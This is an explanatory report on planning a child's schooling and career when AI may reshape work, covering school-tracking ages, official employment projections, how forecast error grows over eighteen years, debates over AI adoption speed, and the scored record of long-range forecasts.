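# Planning a Child's Education and Career When Technology Is Changing Fast

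## The decision and its eighteen-year span

Planning a child's education means choosing schooling, savings and training for work that is many years away. Some choices, such as which nursery to use, are small and easy to undo, but others, such as a vocational programme at fifteen or a degree in a single field, can shape a person's options for decades. The *planning horizon* is the time between a decision and the outcome it is meant to serve. For a child born in December 2026, it is about eighteen years to the start of adult life and roughly sixty-five to the end of a career. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes planning harder because it may change which skills employers pay for within one childhood.

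### A calendar for a child born in December 2026

School systems differ, but in the typical one children start pre-primary education at 3, primary school at 6 and upper secondary school at 15, and they finish at 18. *Selecting and grouping students* gives these ages, based on the 2022 round of PISA, a survey of fifteen-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In almost all OECD countries, most five-year-olds attend early education, according to the OECD's *Education access, participation, and progression*.

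A child born in December 2026 would start school about 2031 in countries where school starts early, and a year or two later where primary school begins at six. The child would choose subjects about 2040, turn 18 in December 2044, and finish a first degree about 2048, or a year later where degrees take four years. They would reach 65 in December 2091 and 70 in December 2096, if they retire at either age.

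| Decision | When | Who decides | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early schooling | 2029–2033 | Parents | Low: the child can change school |
| Saving for education | From birth | Parents | Low for ordinary savings; higher if tax relief depends on spending the money on education |
| Subjects | About 2040 | Child, parents and school | Moderate: dropping mathematics, for example, can rule out some degrees |
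| Academic or vocational track | About 2037 in the earliest systems, 2041–2042 in most | Family and school, with grades often decisive | Moderate to high, depending on the country |
| Degree and field | Applications about 2044 | Student, and the universities that admit | High after the first year or two of fees and study |
| First occupation | About 2045–2049 | The young adult and employers | Depends on how much of the training is useful elsewhere |

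Parents have most say over the early decisions, most of which are easy to reverse. By the time a wrong choice has serious consequences, the child is nearly an adult and the parents are advisers. The choice between academic and vocational tracks is an exception in some countries. The OECD found that Austria and Germany begin selecting children for different programmes at age 10, and that fifteen of the school systems in PISA 2022 select before 14. The average age of first selection across OECD countries is 14.3, and the most common is 15. A family in Munich may therefore face this decision in 2037, while families in most other places would have four or five more years to see how technology develops.

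Families do not decide alone. The OECD lists student and family preferences, academic performance and teachers' recommendations among the criteria countries use to place students in upper secondary programmes. A child's grades may therefore lead to a different track from the one a parent chose with 2044 in mind.

### What the track decides, and how far it binds

Economists use the term *human capital* for the knowledge, skills and health that make a person productive. A nurse's training and physical strength are both human capital. *General skills*, such as reading, are useful in many occupations. *Occupation-specific skills* lose most of their market value outside one occupation. An air traffic controller's command of radio procedure, for example, is worth very little in a bank. Many skills fall between the two, including computer programming, and much of the argument over teaching children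 to code is about how general a skill it is.

The choice of track is partly a choice between these two kinds of skill. General upper secondary programmes prepare students for university and other tertiary education, while vocational programmes aim to teach skills for specific occupations and prepare students to go straight into work, according to the OECD's *How do upper secondary and post-secondary non-tertiary education systems support students' progression*. On average across OECD countries, 44% of upper secondary students were in vocational programmes in 2023.

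On paper, the vocational route is fairly easy to leave. The OECD counted 77% of vocational students in programmes that give direct access to tertiary education. But that access can be limited. Vocational graduates in Norway and Spain can go straight on to higher vocational programmes but not to universities, and those in the Netherlands can enter professional bachelor's degrees but not academic ones. Of the vocational graduates who started a bachelor's degree, 65% had completed it three years after the expected date, compared with 72% of students from general programmes. Some of that gap probably reflects who chooses each track, so it is a poor measure of how much the track itself disadvantages a student who changes course.

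The rules for reversing an educational choice can also change while a child is growing up. Sweden's 2011 reform stopped vocational programmes from automatically qualifying students for higher education, and another reform restored that eligibility in autumn 2023. A child born in 2008 was three at the first change and fifteen at the second, so a plan made at birth around either rule would have been wrong for part of their childhood.

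The choice of degree comes later, but it is also binding because students commit money and years to it. In the Fortune commentary *Let 17-year-olds change their minds*, vandenBerg (2026) criticized colleges for making 17-year-old applicants stake their futures on a guess, and argued that AI has raised the stakes. The child born in December 2026 will have to make that guess in 2044, and the option to postpone or revise it may be worth paying for.

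### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Families who want to guess less turn to statements about the future, which come in several easily confused forms. A *forecast* states what will happen, ideally with a probability, such as "there is a 70% chance that the United States will have more software developers in 2035 than in 2025." A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Judging calibration takes a long record of forecasts. One wet afternoon, for example, cannot show whether a weather service's rain percentages are accurate.

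A *projection* is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. The best-known career figures in the United States are projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for employment data, publishes every year for the following ten years. The Bureau wrote in *Employment Projections* (2026) that it does not intend them as a forecast. Their assumptions include full employment in the target year and technological progress at roughly its historical pace.

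The Bureau's method assumes that nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so its projections cannot show a general shortage of work, whatever AI does. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, projected output and productivity would rise but projected employment would not change. The projections can still show one occupation shrinking relative to another. The method could in principle account for AI helping some industries much more than others, but the Bureau has no data on which industries those would be, so it keeps to the historical pattern. It also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

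The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes a reasonable case for the cautious assumption in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, arguing that it has generally held up, partly because employers and workers need time to fit a new technology into their work. Still, the Bureau names parents among the users of its projections, and a parent who reads "10% growth" as a prediction overlooks that the figure depends on this assumption.

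A *scenario* is a description of a possible future, with or without a probability attached, that people use to test a plan. One example is a 2044 in which AI does most office work and jobs caring for the old pay better than they do now. People can ask how a given education would fare in that future without believing it will happen. In practice, people use the terms loosely, and the Bureau itself describes its projections as a potential scenario.

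### The child born in 2008

The eighteen-year planning period for a child born in 2008 ended in 2026. What could careful parents have known in 2008?

They could have known that software looked like an excellent career choice. The Bureau's *2008-09 Editions of the Occupational Outlook Handbook* (2007) ranked applications software engineers fourth among the fastest-growing occupations for 2006 to 2016, with projected growth of 44.6%, behind only network analysts and two kinds of home care aide. The Bureau's page for younger readers, *Computer Software Engineer* (2008), gave the same outlook in simpler words.

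The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Mathematical Occupations*, a reprint from the same Handbook, projected that the number of software engineers, who work out what users need and design the system, would grow by 38%, from 857,000 to 1,181,000. It projected a 4% decline for computer programmers, who turn the design into code. The Bureau gave two main reasons for the decline. Companies could send routine programming to countries with lower wages, and better tools were letting other people, including ordinary users, write more of their own programs. The second reason is the closest thing to a hint of what came later. Very attentive parents might have concluded that designing software was a safer aim than writing code.

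The mass campaign to teach children to code came some years later. President Obama issued a call to action on computer science education in December 2013, when the child was about five (White House, *New Commitments to Support Computer Science Education*, 2014). So parents in 2008 would have been slightly ahead of the standard advice.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write working code from a request in ordinary English. The child was 14, almost exactly the average age at which OECD countries first sort students into programmes. By the time the child was 18, the campaigners had changed course too. Code.org, a nonprofit behind much of the coding curriculum in American schools, announced in June 2026 that it was renaming itself CodeAI, as Langreo (2026) reported in *Momentum Builds to Expand Coding Education to Learning About AI*. Its chief executive, Karim Meghji,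 told Langreo that it would keep teaching coding but would change how deeply and for how long.

The employment figures so far do not show that the 2008 advice was bad. The United States had about 1.72 million software developers in 2025, roughly twice the number of software engineers in 2006, though the two categories do not match exactly. Their median pay was $135,980, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Someone who was already 18 in 2008 and followed the projections into software could have done very well for the next fifteen years.

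The child born in 2008 is in a different position and will not leave university until about 2030. The signs for job prospects at that date are mixed. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) was still citing projected growth of 15.8% in software developers' jobs from 2024 to 2034. The next projections, in August, put growth from 2025 to 2035 at 10%, still well above the 3% for all occupations. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, reported New York Federal Reserve figures showing 7% unemployment among recent computer science graduates, against 5.6% among recent graduates in general. The significance of such figures is disputed, and EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* criticised how commentators had used an earlier set. In any case, the graduates in Ngo's figures were between 22 and 27 in 2024, so they were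 born around the turn of the century and mostly chose their degrees before ChatGPT existed.

So the careful parents of 2008 had decent projections up to 2016, when the child was eight. They had nothing comparable for the years when the child would look for work, and they could not have found it by reading more carefully.

### December 2026

AI systems can now hold a conversation, write prose, make images and video, and work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps with little supervision. The strongest often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The AI company Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). People still play a large part in the work. At Google DeepMind, another leading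 developer, about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026).

Parents of a child born this month are in much the same position as parents in 2008, but the technology they face is changing faster. The newest official projections run to 2035, when this child too will be eight, and experts disagree widely about when AI will match human specialists. This raises the questions of what anyone can know about work in the 2040s and what a family should do about the rest.

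## Why forecasts worsen with distance and with faster change

A forecast made in 2026 about work in 2044 covers eighteen years, and how wrong it is likely to be depends on how errors build up from year to year. The examples below use an imaginary occupation with 100,000 workers in 2026. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not a guide to any real job.

### Shocks that add up

Suppose the best forecast is that employment in this occupation will stay the same, but each year an unforeseen event, such as a recession or a new law, moves it up or down by about 3%. After one year the forecast will typically be off by 3%, or 3,000 workers. After eighteen years it will typically be off by much less than eighteen times that, because good and bad years partly cancel out. If the shocks are independent of one another, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of years, so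 after eighteen years it is 3% times the square root of 18, or about 12.7%.

The error grows more slowly as the years pass, so a forecaster would have to look seventy-two years ahead instead of eighteen to double it. Doubling the yearly shock from 3% to 6% has the same effect, raising the typical error at eighteen years to about 25%.

This assumes that shocks last. If employment always returned to a fixed trend line after a bad year, a forecast for 2044 could be as accurate as one for 2027. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared the two assumptions using the costs of technologies such as solar panels. Their forecasts were more accurate on average when they treated each shock as permanent, a model called a random walk. Their model matched the actual errors better when they also let each year's shock partly carry over into the next, which makes long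 forecasts even less certain.

### A trend that nobody knows

The example so far assumes that the forecaster knows the underlying trend. If the assumed trend is wrong, the yearly errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel out. A trend that is uncertain by 2 percentage points a year adds about 36 points of error over eighteen years. If the imaginary occupation grows by 2% a year instead of staying level, it will have about 143,000 workers in 2044, compared with about 70,000 if it shrinks by 2% a year.

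In the first year, this error is smaller than the 3% from shocks. It exceeds the error from shocks early in the third year, and by the eighteenth it is almost three times as large. Together, the two give a typical error of about 38%, and nearly all the uncertainty about 2044 comes from the trend.

Forecasters usually estimate a trend from past data, and a longer record gives a better estimate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the formula for the random walk:

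expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of the yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term τ accounts for accumulated shocks, and τ²/m accounts for error in the estimated trend. The two are equal when a forecaster looks as far ahead as the data go back. With 3% shocks and eighteen years of data, an eighteen-year forecast is typically off by 18%. With six years of data, it is typically off by about 25%.

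By this formula, a forecaster with little more than two years of data would estimate the trend with an uncertainty of 2 points a year. Employment records go back for generations, but if a new technology has changed the trend, the older records are of little help, and the forecaster must rely on data from the years since the change.

Farmer and Lafond's results also give some reason for optimism. They tested their method on 53 technologies by using the data available at earlier dates to forecast later costs, then comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with distance much as the theory predicted. Some trends broke, but not so often or so badly that forecasting became useless. The method could still produce a useful forecast over seventeen years. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and in 2015 Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5%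 chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

It is less clear whether the same holds for occupations. A watt of solar capacity will be the same in 2030 as it was in 2013, but an occupation can change while keeping its name, or split in two. DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, points out that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers in 2025. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts fewer developers, presumably because the categories differ.) A correct forecast that programming jobs would halve would have been bad advice for a child who liked computers.

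Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested forecast ranges for economic quantities such as interest rates. Ranges from a random-walk model were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, meaning they contained the actual value about as often as they were supposed to. No model in the study was well calibrated at 50 years, about the length of a working life.

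### The chance of a break

Some changes are too abrupt to treat as a shock or a slightly wrong trend. Call it a break in demand when employers permanently stop wanting most of what an occupation offers. If the chance of a break is f each year, the chance of at least one in T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year without a break. Raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through T years without one. Over eighteen years, the chance of at least one break is 42% if the yearly chance is 3%, and 67% if it is 6%.

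Most people underestimate how much a small yearly risk accumulates over many years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe this as a well-replicated finding in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Their example is a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly chances gives 100%, which is too high, while averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. Parents who hear that an occupation has "only" a 3% chance of collapsing this year could easily make the second mistake and treat 3% as the long-term risk.

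The formula requires the yearly chance, f, to stay the same and the years to be independent. In practice, nobody knows f. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the chance of a break within eighteen years is about 38%, which is only slightly less than if f were known to be 3%, so the risk remains.

### When change speeds up

If technology changes twice as fast as it used to, eighteen years will bring as much change as thirty-six years did before. Thirty-six years before December 2026 was 1990, when the World Wide Web was not yet open to the public. On this assumption, forecasting the 2044 job market now is about as hard as forecasting today's job market would have been in 1990.

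| Source of error (illustrative) | After 1 year | After 18 years | After 18 years at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks of 3% a year | 3% | 12.7% | 18% |
| Trend uncertain by 2 points a year | 2 points | 36 points | 72 points |
| 3% yearly chance of a break | 3% | 42% | 67% |

The last column assumes events of the same size arrive twice as often. If they arrived at the old rate but were twice as large, the error from shocks would be about 25% instead of 18%. Either way, the trend contributes the most error. An error of 72 points means the imaginary occupation could end up about twice or half as large as forecast.

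### Why a plan is riskier than a forecast

When a forecaster revises a wrong forecast, a student already three years into a degree cannot get those years back, and any occupation-specific skills will be of little use in other occupations. Students also have to look further ahead because training takes time. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2044 needs to know what employers will want in 2048 and for some decades afterwards.

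Breaks are harmful mainly after a child has committed to an occupation. A break in 2032 would do little harm to a child born in 2026, because the family would see it long before the child chose anything. If the chance of a break is 3% a year, someone who commits to an occupation at 18 has a 42% chance of seeing it break by age 36.

Putting off training is also risky. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) considered people who stop building skills because they expect AI to replace them. If AI instead amplifies what people can do, Narayanan argued, they will have missed the best time in history to build those skills. A teenager who drops mathematics because machines can do it takes the same risk.

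An investor handles this sort of uncertainty by spreading money around. Imagine someone who could own a small share in each of twenty occupations, every one with an independent error of 12.7%. The errors would largely cancel, leaving about 2.8% on the whole collection. An education ministry is in something like this position, because it trains people for hundreds of occupations and can be wrong about many of them without disaster. A child will usually have one occupation at a time, so the same forecast can be good enough for the ministry and too poor for the child. (The ministry has a problem of its own, as many students may respond to the same forecast.)

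The natural substitute for a portfolio is a second choice of occupation, such as accounting if law does not work out. This works well when the two occupations fail for unrelated reasons. If each has a 42% chance of a break over eighteen years and the risks are independent, the chance that both break is about 18%.

But a general technology can affect many occupations at once. Suppose that, of the 3% yearly risk, 2 points come from risks that affect both occupations together and 1 point comes from risks specific to each. Each occupation still has a 42% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail rises to about 32%. If a person's first choice fails, the second will also have failed about three times in four.

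AI could create this kind of shared risk. Narayanan predicted, in an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. Law and accounting contain many such tasks. A back-up protects a child better if it depends on different things, such as physical work or a patient's trust, although nobody can be sure that AI and robotics won't affect those. A shared shock can also help, since a technology that makes many kinds of work more productive may raise demand for several of them.

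### The case for slow adoption

The doubled pace in the table is an assumption about how fast work changes, and rapid progress in AI laboratories does not prove it. The best-known argument against it is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades.

On one view, a new technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People then have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to change their procedures and sometimes wait for new laws. Better AI speeds up the early stages more than the late ones. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses one of these limits, using the example of self-driving cars. Developers need to learn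 from failures on real roads, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that releasing a product to millions of people does not mean that they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

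The figures for 2026 fit this view fairly well. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. The share answering yes to the wider question rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Recent averages were 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees but 23.8% for those with 20 to 49, according to calculations in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026).

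AI use has so far had little visible effect on the number of jobs. When the Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found much wider adoption, at 69% of firms, probably because its questions and mix of firms were different. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years.

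This is good evidence against expecting a collapse in jobs next year, but much weaker evidence about 2044. If the share of American businesses using AI keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, as it has since November 2025, nearly all of them would be using it by about 2036, when a child born this month is nine. At half that pace, it would take until about 2045, when the child is eighteen. Adoption seldom follows a straight line, and using AI for something is far from reorganising a business around it. Still, if the change takes decades, much of it will happen within one childhood. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks the AI revolution could take a century, which would cover this child's entire career.

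Gradual change can also add up. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has taken over much of the coding but little of the work of deciding what to build or being accountable for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but releases by only 30%. They also cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. If that gap lasted eighteen years, the occupation would be about 40% smaller than it would have been without AI, even with no mass layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the effect comes through slower hiring, which matters most to people looking for a first job.

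Narayanan and Kapoor don't think slow change is easy to forecast either. In their 2025 guide, they call AI's social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess" and decline to describe 2035 or 2045. In a 2026 talk, Narayanan predicted that the jobs of the future will be radically different. Their view, if correct, is a good reason to doubt the doubled pace, but it does little to narrow the uncertainty about the trend, which was already the largest part of the error.

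### Systems that could do whole jobs

Critics reply that past delays may be a poor guide to AI. Factories took a long time to benefit from electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. A system that could do a whole job might require much less redesign. An employer could give it the same instructions as a new recruit, and it could help with the reorganisation. New firms could also use such systems from the start and compete with firms that were slow to adopt them.

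The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it will, there will be almost no jobs left for people. theahura sees no reason why it should stop short of that, since companies can pay people to be recorded doing a task and then train AI on the recordings. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the worry that displaced workers might also have fewer kinds of work to move into than in the past. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would do if machines took that over too.

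The adoption figures cannot settle this, because they measure how quickly firms take up tools that help with parts of a job, not how quickly they would take up a replacement for the whole job. Even if AI can be trained on any given task, employers, courts and customers may not accept it without a person in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to use law and custom to keep people accountable, and they think many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, so better AI cannot remove them. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay critical of their view, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, nine years before this child turns 18.

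Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they may be wrong, and more likely so if AI becomes able to improve itself. They say that if they are wrong, their whole view will probably be wrong, not just parts of it. In the terms used above, they expect gradual change with some chance of a break, but they have not estimated that chance.

The speed of adoption matters to a family mostly because it determines how much warning they will get. If firms take ten years or more to reorganise around a new kind of AI, the signs should be visible by 2040, when the child chooses subjects. The family would then need to forecast only four years ahead, to 2044. In the imaginary occupation, the typical error from shocks is 6% over four years and 12.7% over eighteen. If systems that can do whole jobs spread within two or three years of their invention, the change could come in the middle of a degree.

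## Long-range forecasts that have been scored

The arithmetic of error gives a reason to distrust eighteen-year forecasts, but a better test is to check how past forecasts of that length turned out. Few good records exist, and the best cover nuclear weapons, national borders and economic growth, not jobs. They still give some idea of which parts of the 2040s a family can foresee.

### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

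In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser studied the accuracy of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes such forecasts when it decides on grants. He found plenty of old forecasts but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they never said how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could fit that description in several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Career advice often has the same fault, as in "there will always be work for people who understand technology," which nobody could mark as wrong.

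Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual number, but their figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and without them nobody can tell whether a forecaster was calibrated. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but far too confident if they were 90% sure.

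A high score may also mean only that the questions were easy. One remedy is to compare the forecaster with a *naive model*, a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". Muehlhauser found that this comparison was usually impossible for old forecasts. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises seems to have gone back to check the results.

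This means that most of the evidence for or against long-range forecasting is anecdotal, not that such forecasting fails. Anyone can pick anecdotes to suit their view, and two of the precise forecasts on Muehlhauser's list could be used to support opposite conclusions. In 1980 forecasters expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only 3% above the true figure of about 6.15 billion. In 1967 others expected the European Economic Community to have 370,000 megawatts of installed power in 2000, a hundred times its planned level for 1970. They must have meant nuclear power, because Europe's total capacity was already far larger than that planned level. By 2000 the community had become the European Union and grown from six members to fifteen, but it still had only about 120,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity.

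### Three science fiction writers

*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) takes a more hopeful view. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test that, Karnofsky asked Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

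Karnofsky's choice of writers was sensible because all three thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories, so he was not picking people because they had turned out to be right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, 475 files in all, and found hundreds of predictions. It graded each for accuracy and for difficulty, which ranged from things everyone already knew to things no existing trend suggested. Karnofsky then looked at the predictions for at least thirty years ahead.

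Asimov got about half of his scored predictions right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke had a similar success rate with less impressive predictions. Heinlein got about 35% right, and many of those were hard to interpret or very safe, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it. Karnofsky called the three writers' record "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

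Karnofsky acknowledged that there was no benchmark. Whether 50% is good depends on how hard the predictions were, which is a matter of opinion. For example, after Karnofsky drafted the article, Arb lowered the difficulty grade of one of Clarke's predictions. Karnofsky thought the prediction was impressive and disagreed with the change.

The blogger Dan Luu judged a different set of futurists much more harshly, scoring the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. Karnofsky had described Kurzweil's record as somewhere between mediocre and fine. Both are careful readers, so the percentages partly measure how strict the reader is. Luu's explanation of why the forecasts failed may be more useful than the scores. Kurzweil, for instance, tended to assume that exponential progress had to continue and to interpret the evidence optimistically.

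Karnofsky's evidence suggests that people can predict some things about technology thirty years ahead, but it gives a parent little to act on. A list of ten promising careers, of which five will turn out well, is only useful to someone who knows which five, and the writers gave no probabilities that might have helped a reader choose.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock was long a leading source of pessimism about long-range forecasts. In the 1980s and 1990s he collected thousands of probability forecasts about world politics, mostly for one to five years ahead, and found that they became less accurate the further ahead they looked. In 2015 he and a co-author wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

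But the project had included a few questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 the answers could be scored. Tetlock and colleagues published the results, which are the best available test of long-range human judgement.

In 1988 the researchers asked 13 people how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they asked 34 people the same question, and also how likely various countries were to have their borders changed by secession, force or negotiation. Four people in the first group and eleven in the second specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine in the second specialized in border conflicts. The others were well-educated generalists.

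Tetlock's team chose variables that change slowly. Each had to change in fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years, but in more than 5%, because otherwise "no" would almost always be correct. The team also left out cases where change was implausible. For nuclear weapons, they excluded countries like Iceland, because including them would have made every forecaster look more accurate. They kept countries with a current or abandoned weapons programme, or with a plausible ability to start one. For borders, they kept disputes and secession movements that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine becoming serious.

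The team measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that went on to test a bomb than to one that did not, with ties counting as half. Someone who guesses at random scores 0.5, and someone who always ranks the two correctly scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators on the study, reports that the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear questions. The specialists had scored 0.98 at five years, so their accuracy was almost the same at 25.

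AUC only measures ranking. A forecaster who gave 2% to everything that happened and 1% to everything that didn't would score a perfect 1 despite being badly calibrated. So the team also used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
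|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a change occurred | 12% | 23% |
| AUC, specialists | 0.97 | about 0.75 |
| AUC, generalists | 0.89 | about 0.75 |
| Brier score, specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, "nothing changes" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brier score, always give the average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Both groups beat both naive models, even though the second model used the actual rate of change over the 25 years, which nobody could have known at the start.

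The specialists predicted border changes no better than the generalists, and everyone's accuracy fell more steeply with time, from an AUC of about 0.86 at five years to about 0.75. For borders that changed within 25 years, the specialists had given an average probability of 37% and the generalists 41%. They had given 14% to borders that didn't change. So they had a fair idea of which borders were more likely to change, but they still thought most of the changes that happened were improbable.

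The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues discuss, offers one possible explanation for the difference. In his view, expertise helps when events follow regular causes that are not obvious to outsiders. A country needs particular materials, engineers and motives to build a nuclear bomb, so a specialist knows what to look for, but borders change for too many different reasons. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. They gave Taiwan a 1% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years and Saudi Arabia 6%, compared with the generalists' 7% and 14%. But both groups put Iran at roughly 50%.

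In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), the political scientist Paul Poast was impressed that the forecasters had classified over 90% of cases correctly. That figure overstates their skill, because always answering "no" would have been right about 92% of the time. Over all three horizons, the nuclear specialists were on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts and the generalists in 94%. The ranking and Brier scores are better evidence of skill.

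### Problems with the 25-year study

Tetlock's team acknowledged the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters had to rush, taking about a minute per country. The probability scale went up in steps of 10 points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to call it zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero.

The number of events was even smaller, because the nuclear result depends on just three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. The researchers also could score the forecasts against only one course of history. They checked how the scores would have changed if Iran had built a bomb, and the specialists kept their lead. But if a nuclear war had broken out, the specialists would have looked worse than the generalists, because they had thought it less likely.

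The researchers largely agree that their test could be criticized as too easy. They described the questions as a deliberately biased sample from a placid period of history. An easy test was reasonable because they wanted to find out whether anyone could forecast anything 25 years ahead.

The study's results are a poor guide to technology because its selection rule excluded any variable that changes in more than 25% of cases over 25 years, which is equivalent to a risk of about 1.1% a year. An occupation with a 3% yearly chance of disruption would have a 53% chance of it over the same period, so the study would have excluded it.

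The forecasters also received a list of about twenty candidates. A parent in 1997 could not have had a complete list of the occupations of 2022, because some, such as making videos for social media, did not exist yet.

When the researchers averaged the forecasts of several people, the average was more accurate than most of the individuals, and the benefit was largest at 25 years. Errors partly cancel when people make different mistakes. This may also apply to families, and one that has to rely on opinions about the distant future would probably do better to average several than to follow the most confident one. Averaging does not correct a mistake that everyone makes.

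### Economic growth, prices and interest rates

Economists have an advantage over political forecasters because they can test a method on 150 years of data without waiting for new results. Lunsford and West did this for ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They gave six simple models only the data up to a certain year and used each model to produce a range for the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the test. The ranges were supposed to contain the true average 68% of the time.

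The results depended on the variable. For variables that tend to return to a long-run average, such as growth and inflation, a model that let each year's value partly carry over into the next worked well. Its forecast ranges typically contained the true value 70% of the time at 10 years and 66% at 25. For interest rates, which can move a long way without returning, the best model was the random walk, which treats every change as permanent. The corresponding figures were typically 70% and 72%.

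A simpler model, which treated each year as an independent draw around the past average, produced much narrower ranges because it left out real uncertainty. At 25 years, those ranges contained the actual value only 42% of the time for growth and similar variables, and 9% of the time for variables that wander, such as interest rates. For the wandering variables, the random walk's ranges were typically more than six times as wide.

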